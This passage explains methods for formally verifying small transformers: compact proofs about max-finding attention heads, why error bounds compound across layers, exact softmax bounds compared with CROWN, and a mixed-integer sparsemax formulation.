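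The shortest proofs group all the numbers that are at least some distance $g$ below the maximum, instead of checking each third number separately. They assume that all the attention these numbers get goes to the one whose value harms the output most. Suppose $g = 2$ and scores rise by exactly 1.24 per step. A number in the group then scores at least 2.48 below the maximum, so three of them together get at most 20% of the weight. If the model would still give the right answer with that 20% all on the most harmful value, a single check covers the whole group. If not, the proof has to count those inputs as errors, although the model may get them right.

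Shorter proofs therefore give weaker guarantees:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Grouped numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Grouped numbers, without averaging | 2 million | 34.9% |

The averaging in the third row makes the accuracy guarantee less pessimistic. When two parts of the model depend on the same number, a fast proof may assume the worst case for each part separately, even though no single number produces both. Splitting one part into its average and a small deviation confines this mismatch to the deviation. On these models, averaging doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

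### Why small errors compound

Interpreting the head as "attend more to larger numbers" is very accurate. One direction in the table of attention scores between tokens is about 620 times stronger than the next, so keeping only that direction causes little error. But the table is a product of several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

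The leftover parts look like noise, which usually cancels out. If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, their sum is typically around 10, but a proof without information about the signs must allow for 100. Multiplying out the matrices would reveal the true error, but it would take the time that the proof was meant to save. In one of the fast proofs, the guarantee was 63% with one choice of bound for the leftover parts and 0.0003% with another.

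Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why errors don't build up. Rounding values to 0 or 1 between layers would provide one, but the models they studied have no MLPs to do the rounding.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate compact proofs for language models. It uses a crosscoder, a trained dictionary of features that describes the activations of many layers at once. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the error bound after layer $l$, the proof has

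$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l$$

where $K_l$ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference and $\delta_l$ is the new error. If $K_l$ were 10 in each of four layers, an early error could grow 10,000-fold. For a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the bounds were informative within a single MLP layer but not for the whole network. That model is about 4,000 times larger than the ones that find the maximum of four numbers. The trillion-parameter Kimi K2 is about 125 million times larger than those.

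### Bounding softmax or replacing it

Most transformer verifiers try only to prove that the model's answer for one input stays the same under any small change to that input. They compute bounds on softmax's outputs, so they don't need discrete attention.

A verifier of this kind often knows only an interval for each attention score. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, show how to find the exact minimum of a head's output under these conditions, for fixed values. Suppose three positions have the values 0, 4 and 8, and each score can be anywhere between 0 and 1. The minimum always occurs with every score at one end of its interval, and with the high scores on the smallest values. That leaves four cases:

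| Positions with score 1 | None | Value 0 | Values 0 and 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 4 | 2.54 | 2.93 | 4 |

The minimum is 2.54. With 64 positions, there are 65 cases to compare instead of $2^{64}$. No method can get a tighter bound from the intervals alone. The true minimum may be higher, though, because the scores all depend on the same input and may not reach these extremes together.

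Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested the method on image classifiers with one attention layer. The table gives the share of images for which it proved that no permitted change to the pixels alters the answer, compared with an established method called CROWN:

| Task | Largest change per pixel | CROWN | With exact softmax bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
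| Digits 0 and 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Clothing, with an MLP | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |

The first three rows count only images that the model classified correctly. The clothing model's row counts all images, of which it classified 70.8% correctly. That model's attention layer and MLP together have only about 8,000 weights. Although all the models have just one block and no layer normalisation, guarantees become scarce when the task has ten classes.

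Liu and colleagues' ReLU-based bounds address a different source of looseness, the products of queries and keys. They tested ten text classifiers, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, on 1,400 robustness tasks. Each task allowed small shifts in the vectors of selected words, which can represent replacing a word with a synonym. On most tasks, their bounds were more precise than earlier linear ones, but took longer to compute. These models are much more realistic than the one-layer classifiers, but each guarantee still covers only small changes to the word vectors of one sentence.

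A third option is to change the attention function so that an exact description becomes possible. Liao and colleagues did this with sparsemax, which gives low-scoring positions a weight of exactly zero. They expressed verification as a mixed-integer quadratic problem, in which some variables must be whole numbers and some constraints multiply two unknowns. For a position with score $s_j$ and threshold $\tau$, one standard way to write the weight $p_j = \max(0, s_j - \tau)$ uses a variable $z_j$ that is 1 if the position is in the support and 0 if it isn't:

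$$p_j \ge 0, \quad p_j \ge s_j - \tau, \quad p_j \le s_j - \tau + B(1 - z_j), \quad p_j \le B z_j$$

Here $B$ is large enough that a constraint has no effect when it shouldn't apply. If $z_j = 1$, the constraints force $p_j = s_j - \tau$, and if $z_j = 0$, they force $p_j = 0$. One more constraint makes the weights sum to 1. The quadratic constraints come from the attention scores and from multiplying the weights by the values.

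Each setting of the $z_j$ is one attention path, so the solver is doing path analysis, but it can rule out many paths at once instead of listing them. If it finishes, it returns either a proof or a real counterexample. However, the model has to use sparsemax, and the number of yes-or-no variables grows with the square of the text's length. A head that lets every position attend to every position needs 256 of these variables for 16 positions and about 4.2 million for 2,048.
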